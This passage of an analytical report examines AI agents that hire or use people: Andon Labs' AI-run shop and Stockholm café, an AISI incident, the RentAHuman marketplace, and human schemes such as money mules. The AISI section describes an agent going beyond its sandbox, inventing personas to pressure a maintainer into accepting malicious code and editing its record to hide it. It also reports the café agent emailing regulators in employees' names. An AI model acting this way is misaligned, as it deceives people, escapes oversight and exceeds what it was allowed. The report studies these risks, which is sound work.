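Luna wrote the policy and made the recommendation, but people raised the matter, guided the agent's answer, reviewed it and acted on it. Petersson said that a human boss would probably have fired the worker much sooner, and that the company would have stepped in if Luna had reached a wrong or unethical decision. The company had good reason to keep that power because, as the employer, it would be held responsible by a court for an unfair dismissal.

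The episode is fairly good evidence that this AI agent couldn't manage people without help. It also shows that having an employer behind the agent mattered to the workers. Ynet's *AI agent put in charge of human workers* reports that other workers called having an AI manager "nauseating and disgusting", even though they had a company to complain to.

Andon Labs has a commercial interest in how these trials look. *Andon Labs*, its profile on the website of its investor Y Combinator, advertises "Autonomous organizations without humans in the loop". The company also publishes many of its agents' failures, and Petersson told Good Morning America that finding them was part of the purpose. Its reports of failures are therefore easier to trust than its descriptions of the agents' autonomy.

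### A café in Stockholm, 2026

In mid-April Andon Labs opened its Stockholm café, managed by an agent called Mona that ran on Google's Gemini. The company again found the premises and signed the lease, and it gave Mona some starting capital and told it to make a profit. According to Fortune, Mona posted the job listings, screened CVs, interviewed candidates by phone and made the offers. Preparing the coffee was left to the human baristas. Nova News' *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop?* reports that a large screen in the café described the experiment, so customers were better informed than Luna's job applicants had been.

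A café needs more dealings with the authorities than a gift shop. The company said Mona secured the permits itself (Euronews, 2026), and two incidents suggest how it handled such work. Mona applied to the Swedish police for permission to put tables outside, with a sketch of a street it had never seen. Random Chaos' *AI-run Stockholm cafe wastes supplier and police time, raising experiment ethics* criticises the experiment for taking up officials' time in this way. Mona also emailed city regulators in the names of two employees, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*.

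The emails are more relevant to the question of what people supply to AI systems. The two employees knew that they worked for an AI-run café and what the café was for. In the emails, however, the agent used their names where a human name would be more convincing, so they supplied their identities without performing any task. An agent that has hired people knows their names, and probably their addresses and phone numbers, so it can borrow an identity much more easily than it could obtain one, though the deception can be exposed if a regulator telephones the person concerned.

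The café has been less successful as a business. It took in 44,000 kronor, or about $4,700, in its first two weeks, but Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026) reported in May that less than $5,000 of the original budget remained. Mona's orders didn't help. After the eggs, Mona ordered 22.5 kilograms of tinned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches, according to an Andon Labs post quoted in Willison's *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (2026). The baristas began displaying the strangest purchases on a "Hall of Shame" shelf. The sales figures are also hard to interpret, because many customers came for the novelty of a café run by an AI, which would fade if such cafés became common.

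Fortune also reports that the café passed a Swedish labour inspection. This mainly shows that a company with normal contracts and payroll can let an agent handle recruitment without breaking employment rules.

### A maintainer who refused, 2026

In the trials so far, the organisation behind the agent wanted it to find people. In July 2026, an agent tried to recruit someone without being told to. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, was running exercises in which agents had to solve a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how some of the agents went onto the live internet and targeted real people and organisations.

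AISI ran the exercises 122 times with seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of the runs. Seventeen came from Anthropic's Mythos 5, and the other two from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which leaves nine runs for Mythos 5:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| The other five models | 44 | 0 | 0% |
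| All | 122 | 10 | 8% |

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source software project. It needed approval from a maintainer, who decides which changes to accept. The agent researched the project's maintainers, invented several people and used them to press one maintainer to approve the change. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered returning under a new name. The maintainer rejected the code. A member of the public had also become suspicious and examined the code in an isolated environment. AISI found no evidence that anyone was harmed.

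The agent asked only for a single click from somebody with the authority to give it. Had the maintainer agreed, he would have been an unknowing participant in both senses. His refusal supports the sceptics' view that people act as a brake. But the agent's response shows a weakness in that view, because an agent with a supply of false identities can return to the same person as somebody else, hiding the earlier refusals. AISI's security team ended the episode when it noticed unusual data leaving its systems and stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

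The conditions were unusual. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the filters that developers use to block misuse. The agents had no instructions for or against deceiving people. In some runs, AISI had also set up the task wrongly, so the agent believed it could succeed only by going beyond the intended limits. These errors do not fully explain the agents' behavior, because some behaved the same way when they had all the instructions they needed.

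AISI is also uncertain how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people, according to a passage from its technical report quoted by Willison (2026). If the model believed everyone in the exercise was fictional, its behaviour would reveal little about its readiness to deceive a real person. The effect on the maintainer was the same either way. AISI has said it intends to have METR review the incident independently. It declined to be interviewed by Scientific American, so for now the public account is mainly its own.

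### From the trials to ordinary life

The trials show that AI agents can recruit people. Agents wrote adverts, interviewed and selected candidates, and persuaded strangers to give up an evening, all using models that developers have since surpassed. They were worse at the work that followed, such as keeping a rota or remembering a policy, although better models may well improve on that.

These cases can't be used to estimate how often agents recruit people outside trials. Organisations chose them because they were interesting, and news outlets reported them because they were odd. The figures in AISI's table can't be used as rates either, because the runs were not independent. Most of the 19 actions belonged to one sustained effort by one agent, which left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. The 21% for Mythos 5 might have been much lower if each agent had started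 with nothing left over from the others.

The trials are even weaker evidence about an agent with no organisation behind it. ARC gave the model a name and a debit card, and Andon Labs gave its agents leases, payroll and a company to upload documents from. The AI Village agents had much less support, and although they found volunteers easily, they couldn't secure a venue or pay for a pizza. The Mythos 5 agent had no help from AISI in approaching the maintainer, and it failed too. In both cases the agents could reach people easily but failed when they needed someone with authority to agree to something. These are only two cases, and the agents had no money to offer in either. An agent with money might do better, particularly in a marketplace where strangers are already looking for paid work.

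## Measurements of a marketplace where software hires people

RentAHuman, a website that opened in early February 2026, lets AI agents pay strangers to do things for them. Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026) reports that the software engineer Alexander Liteplo developed it with his cofounder, Patricia Tani, and compares it to a bare-bones version of the freelance sites Fiverr and Upwork. Anyone can read its job listings without logging in, so researchers have been able to measure what customers ask for and how they post it. It is much harder to find out how much of the work gets done.

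### How a hire works

Workers create a profile with their skills, location and hourly rate. An agent connects to the site through the Model Context Protocol or a REST API, a common way for one program to send requests to another. It can then search the profiles and message a worker, or post a bounty, which is a task with a stated price that any suitable worker may apply for. According to RentAHuman's home page, *Hire humans for any task*, the customer or its agent then chooses a worker, checks the proof that the job is done, and releases the payment, which the platform has been holding in escrow.

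The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* reported early bounties of $100 for holding up a sign saying that an AI had paid for it, and $5 for photographs of things an AI might find fascinating or confusing. People can also post bounties through a web browser. By late 2026 the home page openly advertised to them, offering to put a sign on a busy corner or find testers for an app.

### Who posted the bounties

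Two independent researchers, Pulak Mehta and Aryan Deshkumar, made the first measurements for *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*. On 20 February 2026 they downloaded every bounty then on public view, 303 in all. Each record carried an identifier whose first letters depended on how the poster had logged in:

| Channel | Bounties | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Model Context Protocol | 47 | 15.5% |
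| REST API | 52 | 17.2% |
| Web browser | 204 | 67.3% |

Software channels accounted for 99 bounties, or 32.7%. The site's server assigns the identifiers, so posters can't easily fake them. Excitement about the launch may have raised the software share, since more than half of the bounties dated from the first week and the share fell to 24.3% afterward.

Each record also listed the type of customer who had posted the bounty. The customer was labeled "human" in 300 of the 303 records, including all 99 for bounties that came through software, so workers could not use the label to identify those bounties. The display name might give a hint, but it was unreliable, since a single account posted as "Claude", "User" and "AnalogLabor".

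The labels had become more varied by 31 May, when YeckehZaare, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, collected 981 listings for *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (2026), all but one of them from RentAHuman. Excluding promotional posts and similar listings left 779 real tasks, including 71 RentAHuman listings that named an agent or bot as the customer. This is an improvement for workers, but customers or the platform supply the labels, and nobody outside has verified them. A worker can probably learn something from the label "agent" but may still learn very little from "human".

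### Why a software channel doesn't prove an AI

Mehta and Deshkumar call 32.7% a lower bound because an agent that operates a web browser would look like a human visitor. It may be a lower bound on automated posting, but the share of bounties that an AI decided to post could be higher or lower. A person with an API key can write a short script that posts twenty bounties with no AI involved, and an agent connected through the Model Context Protocol may have a user who approves every post.

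The listings showed good evidence of automation. Among the software posts, 42% followed the previous one within a minute, compared with 17% of the posts from browsers. One account posted 20 bounties with a median gap of 28 seconds. Many titles were nearly identical. For some listings, workers had to submit their results to an address that always points back to the computer that opens it. This mistake suggests that nobody checked the listings, since a person would probably have noticed it, and that part of the automated system didn't work.

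None of this shows whether an agent or a person chose the task. The most likely cases of an agent hiring on its own initiative are fairly harmless. An account called "Cursor Agent", apparently a programming assistant, advertised seven software and design jobs, possibly without its user's knowledge. Another account offered $90 for the design of a robot shell and explained, "I need a body." An agent may have written that unprompted, or its owner may have asked for it as a joke. Mehta and Deshkumar say they can't rule out a person behind such accounts. They say the misuse they observed directly came from people using the software channels to automate their own schemes.

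YeckehZaare compared the listings by label and found that 75% of those from supposed agents required physical action, compared with 45% of those from supposed humans. One would expect this difference if agents hire people mainly for physical tasks. However, the agent group came from only 20 display names, and 30 of its 72 listings were for research fieldwork, so a few customers who posted many listings could have produced the whole difference. YeckehZaare treats the difference as a hypothesis for a new study to test.

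### What the abusive bounties asked for

For the February study, two coders separately read all 303 bounties and marked those relevant to security. They then sorted these into six classes:

| Class of abuse | Bounties | Median price |
|---|---|---|
| Opening accounts for other people's use | 8 | $13 |
| Standing in for someone else at work | 4 | $60 an hour |
| Gathering or checking information | 12 | $10 |
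| Faking popularity on social media | 5 | $1 |
| Getting around login codes | 1 | $60 |
| Exploiting referral bonuses | 5 | $4 |

The abstract gives $25 as the median price of these services, but that figure is the median for all bounties except two joke offers of about $1 million each.

Mehta and Deshkumar report strong agreement between the coders, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.86. Kappa corrects for chance agreement. It equals (p − c)/(1 − c), where p is the share of cases on which the coders agreed and c is the share expected by chance. The coders disagreed about 24 bounties, so p is 0.92 and kappa can't be higher than about 0.84. If each coder marked about 50 bounties, kappa would be nearer 0.72. That is still respectable, and the error in the reported kappa matters less than what the coders agreed to count.

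Their largest class is the most doubtful. Seven of its twelve bounties were for phoning a public library, and in the one that Mehta and Deshkumar reproduce, the caller only had to confirm the opening hours. The coders also counted a request to meet a man at a door in Barcelona at exactly 19:30 with a cold soft drink. They included these tasks because somebody could use the same method to gather information about a target, but that is true of almost any errand. A much more worrying bounty in the class was for tracking down a named person in San Francisco and approaching them. Both the coders and the workers had only the wording of the bounties to judge by.

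About half of the classified bounties, 18 of 35, sought an account, a verified identity or a person to pose as somebody else. Relatively few of all 303 bounties needed someone to be physically present. Mehta and Deshkumar count 14 and give this as 8.3% of the total, although 14 out of 303 is 4.6%. In this early sample, at least, customers with dubious aims often wanted a person's identity rather than physical work.

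Of the May listings, 48.5% involved physical action, a share quite different from February's. The market may have changed, but the methods also differed. Coders read each May listing in full, whereas the February figure seems to come from a setting for whether remote work is allowed. Many of the May listings also asked workers to expose something personal. Nearly 31% asked for proof of identity, and 24% asked the worker to use or verify an outside account. Such requests are often legitimate, because a customer may need to know that a real person did the job.

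### Abuse on older freelance sites

Most of these services were on sale long before AI agents could buy them. Mehta and Deshkumar cite 2011 and 2012 research by Motoyama and colleagues and Wang and colleagues, which found that about 30% of the jobs on Freelancer.com involved abuse such as opening accounts, solving CAPTCHAs or manipulating social media. Thomas and colleagues found in 2013 that underground merchants had registered 10–20% of all Twitter accounts later flagged as spam and earned between $127,000 and $459,000 in ten months. CAPTCHA-solving services charged as little as $1 per thousand puzzles.

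The 35 classified bounties on RentAHuman are 12% of the total. The definitions differ, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no reason to think a site built for software attracts more abuse than one built for people. The older figures also show how much abuse people can organise without AI help.

RentAHuman makes it easier for software to recruit people for nearly any kind of task. Mehta and Deshkumar rate ordinary freelance platforms as already offering part of this, so RentAHuman differs from them in degree.

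### Whether screening would work

Mehta and Deshkumar saw no sign that the site moderated its content in February. Bounties that openly asked for accounts in bulk stayed up for their full run, and some problematic listings carried the platform's "certified" badge. To see whether simple checks would have helped, they wrote seven rules. Most flag suspicious wording, such as mentions of secrecy or contact outside the platform, and one flags bounties with many openings at a low price. The rules flagged 52 bounties, and Mehta and Deshkumar count all but one as real abuse.

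These numbers don't match the six classes, which add up to only 35. Two of the bounties belonged to two classes at once, so the number of separate bounties may be lower. The rule about cheap work with many places reportedly caught 34 real cases by itself. But bounties in the workplace impersonation and login code classes never offered more than one place each, so at most 30 of the classified cases could have triggered the rule. Either the coders counted some abuse that fits none of the classes, or one of the totals is wrong. If the 35 are the complete list, at least 17 of the 52 flags, about a third, were false alarms.

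The test was also too easy. Mehta and Deshkumar labelled the bounties, wrote the rules, and then tested the rules on the same bounties. They did not count obvious spam as a false alarm when the rules flagged it. When the rules flagged two bounties that one coder had thought borderline, the researchers reviewed them and counted both as abuse. A fair test would use listings that the people writing the rules had never seen.

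Keyword rules performed much worse in YeckehZaare's study. Human coders found 241 listings that asked for proof of identity, and the rules had picked out 25 of them. Those rules looked for demands on workers, not abuse, so the result doesn't refute the February study, but it shows that keywords can miss most of what a human reader finds.

Better keywords wouldn't reveal a customer's purpose, because a request to phone a library uses the same words whatever the call is for. Mehta and Deshkumar also acknowledge that a careful customer could rephrase a listing or split a large job into small ones. Reviewing all of an account's bounties together would be better at detecting split jobs. The account with three display names kept the same identifier, so the platform could see that all 20 bounties came from one customer, even if the workers could not. The same check would have exposed the invented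 solvent scheme if the agent used only one account.

Mehta and Deshkumar also recommend accurate labels for software customers, limits on how fast an account can post, and human approval for risky bounties. The agent labels in the May data partly meet the first recommendation. RentAHuman now advertises verification of workers' profiles on its home page but mentions no vetting of customers or tasks there, though the page may not reflect all its rules.

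### How much work gets done

By the platform's own count, the number of workers has grown quickly. In early February, The News International's *Rent-a-Human lets AI agents hire people for real world tasks* reported the site's claim of more than 81,000 workers and about 80 active agents, or roughly a thousand workers per agent. The site claimed 539,000 workers by 20 February and 787,000 profiles by late 2026. Its home page gives no figure for completed tasks. For such sources, Zhu and Cai sensibly take a product's availability as evidence that somebody deployed it, not that it works reliably.

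Liteplo's profile in Y Combinator's *RentAHuman* claims $20,000 in monthly recurring revenue within two weeks of launch. Recurring revenue normally comes from subscriptions, so it doesn't measure finished jobs.

Even the number of jobs is easy to misread. Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for paid manual labor tasks* reported in February that the site had more than 11,000 job ads. When Mehta and Deshkumar collected their data, the home page listed 12,049 bounties, exactly the number of places offered across their 303 records. A single bounty for social media followers could offer 500 places. Semafor's figure probably counted places too, which would mean the site had a few hundred ads.

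The study's figures for completed work also need correcting. It reports that 295 of the 303 bounties, or 97.4%, were filled or partly filled, which can't be right because 168 were still open. The 295 is almost certainly the number of places filled, which would be 2.4% of the 12,049 on offer. A table in the study gives 0.8%. On either figure, nearly all the places were empty. Nine bounties, mostly social media campaigns, accounted for 194 of the 295.

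The text and the table also give different application totals, with 50,953 in one and 29,953 in the other. The lower number is probably correct, since it equals the sum of the three channels and fits the stated rate of applications per view. It would mean about a hundred applications for every place filled.

A filled place or a "completed" label doesn't necessarily mean that the job was finished. Of the 37 bounties marked completed, 35 had no places filled. Mehta and Deshkumar suspect that customers got applicants to do the work, then closed the bounty without paying. One of them tested this by following an Instagram page, as a bounty required, and sending a screenshot. Nobody accepted the application or paid. But one test is weak evidence of a widespread practice, and many customers may have lost interest and closed the listing. Of the 981 listings that YeckehZaare collected in May, 531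 had been cancelled.

Reece Rogers, a reporter for WIRED, offered himself for hire in February and earned nothing in two days. Futurism's *Man Lets AI Rent His Body* reports that he heard from nobody at $20 an hour, or after he cut his rate to $5. He applied to listen to a podcast and tweet about it for $10, and got no answer. A job putting up flyers fell through after the collection point moved and the posters weren't ready, according to ITC.ua's *Журналист два дня работал на ИИ с платформы RentAHuman*. He could only be paid in cryptocurrency because the option to connect a bank account kept failing.

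Gadget Review's *Rent-a-Human* verified one payment, to the head of an AI company who had checked some files for exposed passwords to online services. It also found that a $40 job to collect a parcel in San Francisco had attracted 30 applicants but was still not done after two days. Semafor mentions that an agent helping to run a convention paid someone to bring more beer.

In March a diver, Karim Alejandro Vazquez Alvarez, returned a lobster to the sea for a bot called Klawfman and filmed it. Futurism's *Liberation Day* reports that the bot announced the release of his $270 from escrow, but Alvarez complained that he had worked two days and received nothing. The people who ran the bot said they had sent the money and blamed the website. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) notes that the law has not settled who is contracting with the worker when an agent posts the task.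 It could be the agent's developer, the account's owner or the platform.

Later coverage doesn't suggest that the market has become much more substantial. In October, iProfesional's *La plataforma donde agentes de IA pueden contratar a personas* (2026) described the typical assignment as short. When YeckehZaare checked two rival sites again in August, one had four postings and the other had no open listings.

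### Whether workers hold back

Few jobs were finished, which is some comfort to anyone worried about harmful ones, but this wasn't because workers refused them. Bounties received a median of 29 applications each. The more dubious ones did at least as well, with 72 applications for one of the impersonation jobs and 79 for the one about login codes. A bounty for opening accounts received 87 applications from 841 views, or about 10%, compared with about 5% for all bounties. There is no sign in these figures that its wording put people off.

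These were applications, and some applicants might have backed out once they understood the job. People who disliked a listing may also have reported it, which the public data wouldn't show. But if anyone raised the alarm about the bulk account bounties in February, it did not get them taken down. That weakens the sceptics' best argument, which was that each refusal leaves a witness who might raise the alarm.

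Rogers backed out of one job when he learned that it involved advertising a start-up. An agent called Adi had offered $110 for delivering flowers to Anthropic, as thanks for creating the chatbot Claude. Rogers knew that he was dealing with an AI, but the listing didn't mention that the note with the flowers would be an advertisement. He stopped replying, and Adi sent him ten messages within 24 hours and then emailed him, according to The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing*. Rogers could easily ignore the messages because he had a salary and didn't need the $110.

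## Records of schemes that used people who did not know

Criminals and intelligence services used people who did not know what they were part of long before software could hire anyone. Police have investigated these schemes, courts have tried some of the participants, and researchers have interviewed others. The tests of AI agents and the RentAHuman data include no comparable records, so human-run schemes provide the best available evidence on unknowing participation. Much of that evidence comes from people the authorities caught, who had good reason to claim they knew nothing.

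### Money mules

A money mule lets criminals move stolen money through a personal bank account. The mule supplies legal capacity, because the account belongs to a real customer the bank has accepted. In Singapore, the minister Josephine Teo said in *Second Reading of the CDSA and CMA Bills* (2023), a speech introducing tougher laws, that scammers used more than 38,000 accounts to launder money from local victims between 2020 and 2022.

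*Lived experiences of money muling* (Jeffreson, Pickles and colleagues, 2026), a study commissioned by the British Home Office, describes interviews with nine former mules. Some had answered job adverts. One had a job interview and received a formal offer letter. Another looked up the company and found nothing wrong, because the recruiters had copied a real firm's website. Others thought they were doing a favour for a colleague, friend or partner. All nine said they hadn't known the money came from crime.

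The study uses an FBI scale. A complicit mule knowingly takes part in a crime, a witting mule suspects one or ignores obvious warning signs, and an unwitting mule has no idea that anything is illegal. People can move along the scale as they learn more. One interviewee, who lived with the recruiter, found out that the money had gone to a gang only by seeing the recruiter's messages.

The study surveyed 99 mules, people who had moved money for others, and most knew the person who recruited them. Together, the mules described 251 separate activities. A friend, relative or partner had made the request in 80% of these, and a complete stranger in 6%. The mules seem to have trusted the people they knew instead of asking the questions that people would normally ask. One mule turned down payment because they were doing a favour for a friend.

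Some mules stopped after a friend or relative confirmed their suspicions. Others stopped when the bank froze the account, the police intervened, or the recruiter made no more requests. Several interviewees lost their bank accounts or received fraud markers that made it harder to find work and housing. But 30% of the mules in the survey reported no consequences at all, so many cases probably never reach a bank's fraud team or a court.

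Singapore's police investigated more than 19,000 mules between 2020 and 2022, and the Singapore Police Force's *CDSA CMA Bill Amendments Overview Infographics* reports 236 prosecuted cases, or about 1.2%. Teo blamed the law, which required prosecutors to prove that a mule knew, or had reasonable grounds to believe, that the money was linked to crime. In *On the Computer Misuse Act*, the MP Sylvia Lim asked whether this explained all the cases that prosecutors had dropped or only some.

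Since February 2024, prosecutors in Singapore have been able to charge money mules with rash or negligent money laundering. A mule is rash if they have suspicions and carry on without checking, and negligent if they miss warning signs an ordinary person would notice. By April 2025, prosecutors had charged more than 230 mules under new sentencing guidelines, and the courts had jailed all the adult offenders, according to The Star's *More than 230 money mules charged under new Singapore sentencing guidelines* (2025).

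In the first half of 2026, police investigated more than 2,900 people and charged at least 470, or about 16%, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026). These figures include scammers as well as mules, so the 16% can't be compared directly with the earlier 1.2%. Convictions under the new law are also weaker evidence of what mules knew, because a court can find someone negligent without deciding that they suspected anything.

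### Names and addresses for North Korean workers

North Korean IT workers are the closest human parallel to an AI agent looking for legal capacity. They can do the programming, but sanctions bar American companies from hiring them. To get hired, they need an American name, an American address and somebody to appear in person when an employer asks.

Between 2019 and 2022, Alexander Travis, Jason Salazar and Audricus Phagnasay let overseas workers use their names to apply for jobs and open bank accounts, and kept the employers' laptops in their own homes. Travis, a serving American soldier, and Salazar also took drug tests for the workers. The U.S. Justice Department's *Justice Department Announces Nationwide Actions to Combat Illicit North Korean Government Revenue* records that all three knew the workers were outside the United States.

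They therefore knew that they were helping to deceive employers. It is less clear whether they knew who would benefit, and even the prosecutor described the workers only as "likely North Korean". The department did not explain how the FBI found the men.

All three pleaded guilty. A judge sentenced Travis to 12 months in prison, according to the U.S. Justice Department's *Three sentenced for facilitating computer access in North Korean sanctions evasion scheme*. The judge also ordered the men to forfeit far more than they had earned:

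| | Earned, at least | Ordered to forfeit |
|---|---|---|
| Travis | $51,397 | $193,265 |
| Salazar | $4,500 | $409,876 |
| Phagnasay | $3,450 | $681,926 |

The forfeitures total about $1.285 million, almost exactly what the victim companies paid in salaries. Phagnasay must forfeit nearly 200 times the minimum he is known to have earned. The overseas workers received most of the salaries, but an American court could order the men named on the contracts to forfeit money.

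Christina Chapman hosted laptops at her home in Arizona. A judge sentenced her to 102 months in prison for a scheme that involved more than 300 companies and brought in over $17 million, according to the IRS's *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme* (2025). Fortune (2025) reported that Chapman claimed not to know that a sanctioned country was involved. Her claim is compatible with her guilty plea, because she could have known that employers were being deceived without knowing which government was behind the scheme.

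The scheme also used the stolen identities of 68 Americans. Some ended up owing tax on wages they had never earned, and one was refused unemployment benefits because a worker was using their Social Security number. Another scheme, described in the U.S. Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme*, used at least 80 stolen identities.

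Nobody asked these people before using their identities, just as nobody asked the café employees whose names Mona put on its emails. They performed no task, so they weren't human components. Their ignorance is easier to believe than a mule's, because they have no suspicious action to explain.

### Saboteurs who did not know their employer

Russian intelligence services have used Telegram to recruit people in Europe for vandalism, arson and other sabotage. The recruits mostly supply physical action, and many know what they are doing but not who they are working for.

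Polish police arrested a man known as Serhiy S. with firelighters and a juice bottle full of paraffin. He had needed money, and somebody on Telegram had asked him to photograph shopping centres and industrial estates in Wrocław, then offered him $4,000 to set fire to one, according to The Week's *The secret lives of Russian saboteurs*. He almost certainly knew this was illegal. The Week, citing The Observer, reports that many such recruits don't realise they are ultimately working for Moscow, while others know what they are doing and why.

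The recruits' ignorance results partly from how the recruiters organise themselves. Russian military intelligence usually uses at least two layers of go-betweens to reach a recruit, according to an official quoted in European Pravda's *Media* (2026), which relays Financial Times reporting. OCCRP's *Make a Molotov Cocktail* cites a German security source as saying that low-level agents often can't tell whether they are working for a secret service or organised crime.

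Dylan Earl probably knew more than most recruits. He was recruited at 21 through Telegram channels linked to the Russian mercenary group Wagner, and he found four other young men to help him burn down a London warehouse with Ukrainian connections in March 2024. He also allegedly planned to burn down a restaurant owned by a critic of Vladimir Putin, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Uses Ex-Wagner Operatives to Recruit Disposable Saboteurs in Europe* (2026). His choice of targets strongly suggests that he saw a political purpose. Militarnyi's *Russian Intelligence Uses Former Wagner Group Recruiters for Sabotage in Europe* gives his sentence as 23 years.

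Militarnyi also reports that the authorities stop most sabotage attempts, partly because amateurs plan badly. This partly supports the view that dependence on people holds harmful projects back. However, investigators would count an arson attack they never connected to Russia as an ordinary fire, so the sabotage's real success rate may be higher.

### The killing of Kim Jong-nam

Prosecutors said that two women smeared the nerve agent VX on the face of Kim Jong-nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader, at Kuala Lumpur airport on 13 February 2017. The women, Siti Aisyah from Indonesia and Doan Thi Huong from Vietnam, said they thought they were playing a prank for a hidden-camera television show. If that was true, they were innocent agents, meaning that somebody else used them to commit a crime and they lacked the guilty mind that the crime requires.

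In August 2018, after six months of prosecution evidence, Judge Azmi Ariffin ruled that the prosecution had established a prima facie case, meaning one strong enough that the defence had to answer it, according to Bernama's *Kim Jong-nam murder* (2018). Although this was not a verdict, he said that the prank defence had not persuaded him. He inferred that the women and four North Koreans had joined in a "well-planned conspiracy", according to Euronews' *Trial to proceed for women accused of assassinating Kim Jong Un's brother* (2018).

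The trial never settled what Aisyah knew. In 2019, prosecutors asked the court to release her but gave no reason, and the court freed her without acquitting her, according to DW's *Indonesian freed in Kim Jong Nam murder trial*. The Lowy Institute argues that Malaysia put its relations with other countries ahead of the details of the case. If so, her release is little evidence either way of whether she was telling the truth.

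Doan was still on trial at that point. The evidence against her was stronger because surveillance cameras had recorded her washing her hands after the alleged attack. She may have washed them because she knew she had handled poison, or only because the substance was greasy.

The four North Korean suspects left the country on the morning of the killing. The two women, who faced the death penalty, were the only suspects the police held.

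### How many people did not know

None of these records gives a reliable share of participants who were unaware:

| Record | What it reports | Source of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews with British mules | All nine were unaware | The mules themselves |
| Singapore's investigations, 2020–22 | Most mules claimed ignorance | Suspects questioned by police |
| Helpers of North Korean workers | Some witting, some unwitting | The FBI, which gives no share |
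| Sabotage in Europe | Recruits often don't know whom they work for | A security official |
| Killing of Kim Jong-nam | Both women claimed ignorance | Defendants in a murder trial |

The British figure of nine out of nine is not decisive, because Jeffreson and colleagues started with 159 contacts and excluded anyone under prosecution. Mules who had knowingly broken the law also had little reason to volunteer for an interview. The researchers say they learned little about witting and complicit mules.

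Organizations defined "unwitting" differently. Charities that support money mules tended to treat people as unwitting if they didn't know where the money came from or that moving it was illegal, even when they had profited. Police and banks put more weight on how much an adult had understood.

Suspects who say they knew nothing may be lying. Teo described a man who sold the login to his national digital identity, then went to the police pretending to be a victim. He confessed only after a long investigation. This is a single case, so it doesn't show how common such lies are.

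Lying by suspects can greatly distort estimates of how many were unaware. Let c be the share of all suspects who claim ignorance, and L the share of suspects who knew but claim they didn't, out of all those who knew. If every unaware suspect says so, the true share of unaware suspects is u = (c − L)/(1 − L). Suppose, for illustration, that police statistics show 90% of suspects claiming ignorance. The true share who were unaware would be 80% if half of those who knew are lying, 50% if 80% of them are, and zero if 90% are, so the statistics alone can't establish how many were unaware.

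Some people are never caught, which makes the estimate harder still, and it isn't obvious whether missing them makes it too high or too low. Someone who suspects nothing may take no precautions and so be easier to catch. But someone who makes a single transfer for a friend may never attract attention, and 36% of the activities in the British survey happened only once.

The best evidence that ignorance is common comes from a poll of people who had nothing to gain by claiming it. In March 2024, Ipsos asked 2,233 people in the UK about three invented cases of money muling. In one, a woman accepts an online job as a "money transfer agent" and opens a personal bank account to handle her employer's transactions. Only 41% said this was illegal, while 30% thought it was legal and 28% didn't know. Just 18% recognised all three cases as illegal.

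The poll did not measure how many people would take such a job, and somebody who thinks it is legal might still find it odd. The poll makes many mules' claims of ignorance believable, but it does not show how many are true. It is less relevant to sabotage, because people recognise arson as a crime.

### If an AI directed the work

None of these schemes had a confirmed AI recruiter. The closest cases from 2025 and 2026 are the trials described earlier, in which AI agents hired shop workers, and AI agents invented people to pressure a software maintainer. Applying the older records to AI is therefore an argument by analogy. The analogy is stronger for the participants than for the organisers, because a bored or indebted person responds to a job offer in much the same way whoever wrote it.

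Recruits already cost organisers very little. The three men in the North Korean case received about 5% of the salaries, based on the Justice Department's minimum figures. Analysts cited by Charter97 (2026) say that recruiters offer saboteurs anything from a few dollars for graffiti to $10,000 for serious crimes, and never pay some of them. AI can't reduce those payments much further, but it could save recruiters most of their time.

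Trust may be harder for an AI agent to gain, since strangers recruited few of the mules. But the survey counted friends and partners whom the mules knew only online, and an agent could pose as one. It could also write a convincing job advert, as Luna did.

An AI agent could probably deal with many more people at once than a human organiser could. Experian's *What do financial organisations need to know about money mules?* reports that Europol identified about 10,700 mules and 474 recruiters in 2023, roughly 23 mules for each recruiter. The real ratio may be lower, because mules are easier to find than recruiters. Software can hold hundreds of conversations at once, although Luna lost track of its attendance policy with a staff of three. Human organisers can also delegate, as Earl's handlers did when they left him to find the other four.

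AI direction might leave more traces than human direction. Word of mouth accounted for 18% of the mule activities in the British survey, and a spoken conversation leaves no record. An AI agent has to recruit through messages, calls or listings, and its software may log every step. Those logs could tell investigators a great deal if someone kept them and the police could obtain them. But written recruitment may still be hard to trace to its source. The Insider reports that 19 of 25 Ukrainian sabotage convictions in 2026 mentioned Telegram, which Russian handlers still use because it lets them stay anonymous.

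Distance already protects many human organisers, which limits the difference an AI agent's lack of fear would make. Singapore's scam syndicates operate mostly from abroad, and the North Korean suspects in the Kim case left the country within hours. But distance does not always protect organisers. Polish police arrested Oleksandr Didenko, a Ukrainian who sold stolen identities to overseas workers, and he was later extradited to the United States. Police can offer an arrested organiser a reason to identify the people above him, which they can't do with software.

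Participants' fear of punishment does not always help the authorities. Professionals in the British study said that mules may avoid coming forward because they expect to lose their bank accounts or to be treated as criminals. Someone who discovers that an AI agent has used them would have much the same reason to keep quiet. This fear would lower the chance, in the earlier calculation about ten hired workers, that a person who recognises the purpose reports it.

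The largest difference between these schemes and one run by an AI agent may be the sponsor. Governments or criminal groups funded these schemes, chose their aims and kept them going, in the North Korean case for years. After Chapman's sentencing, an official quoted by WYSU (2025) said that even North Korea "can't succeed without the assistance of willing U.S. citizens". An AI agent working for a similar sponsor would need the same kind of help. The records are a fairly good guide to how it might get that help, but a poor guide to how an agent without a sponsor would act, since it would have to find money as well as recruits.

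## How an AI-run enterprise gets legal capacity from people

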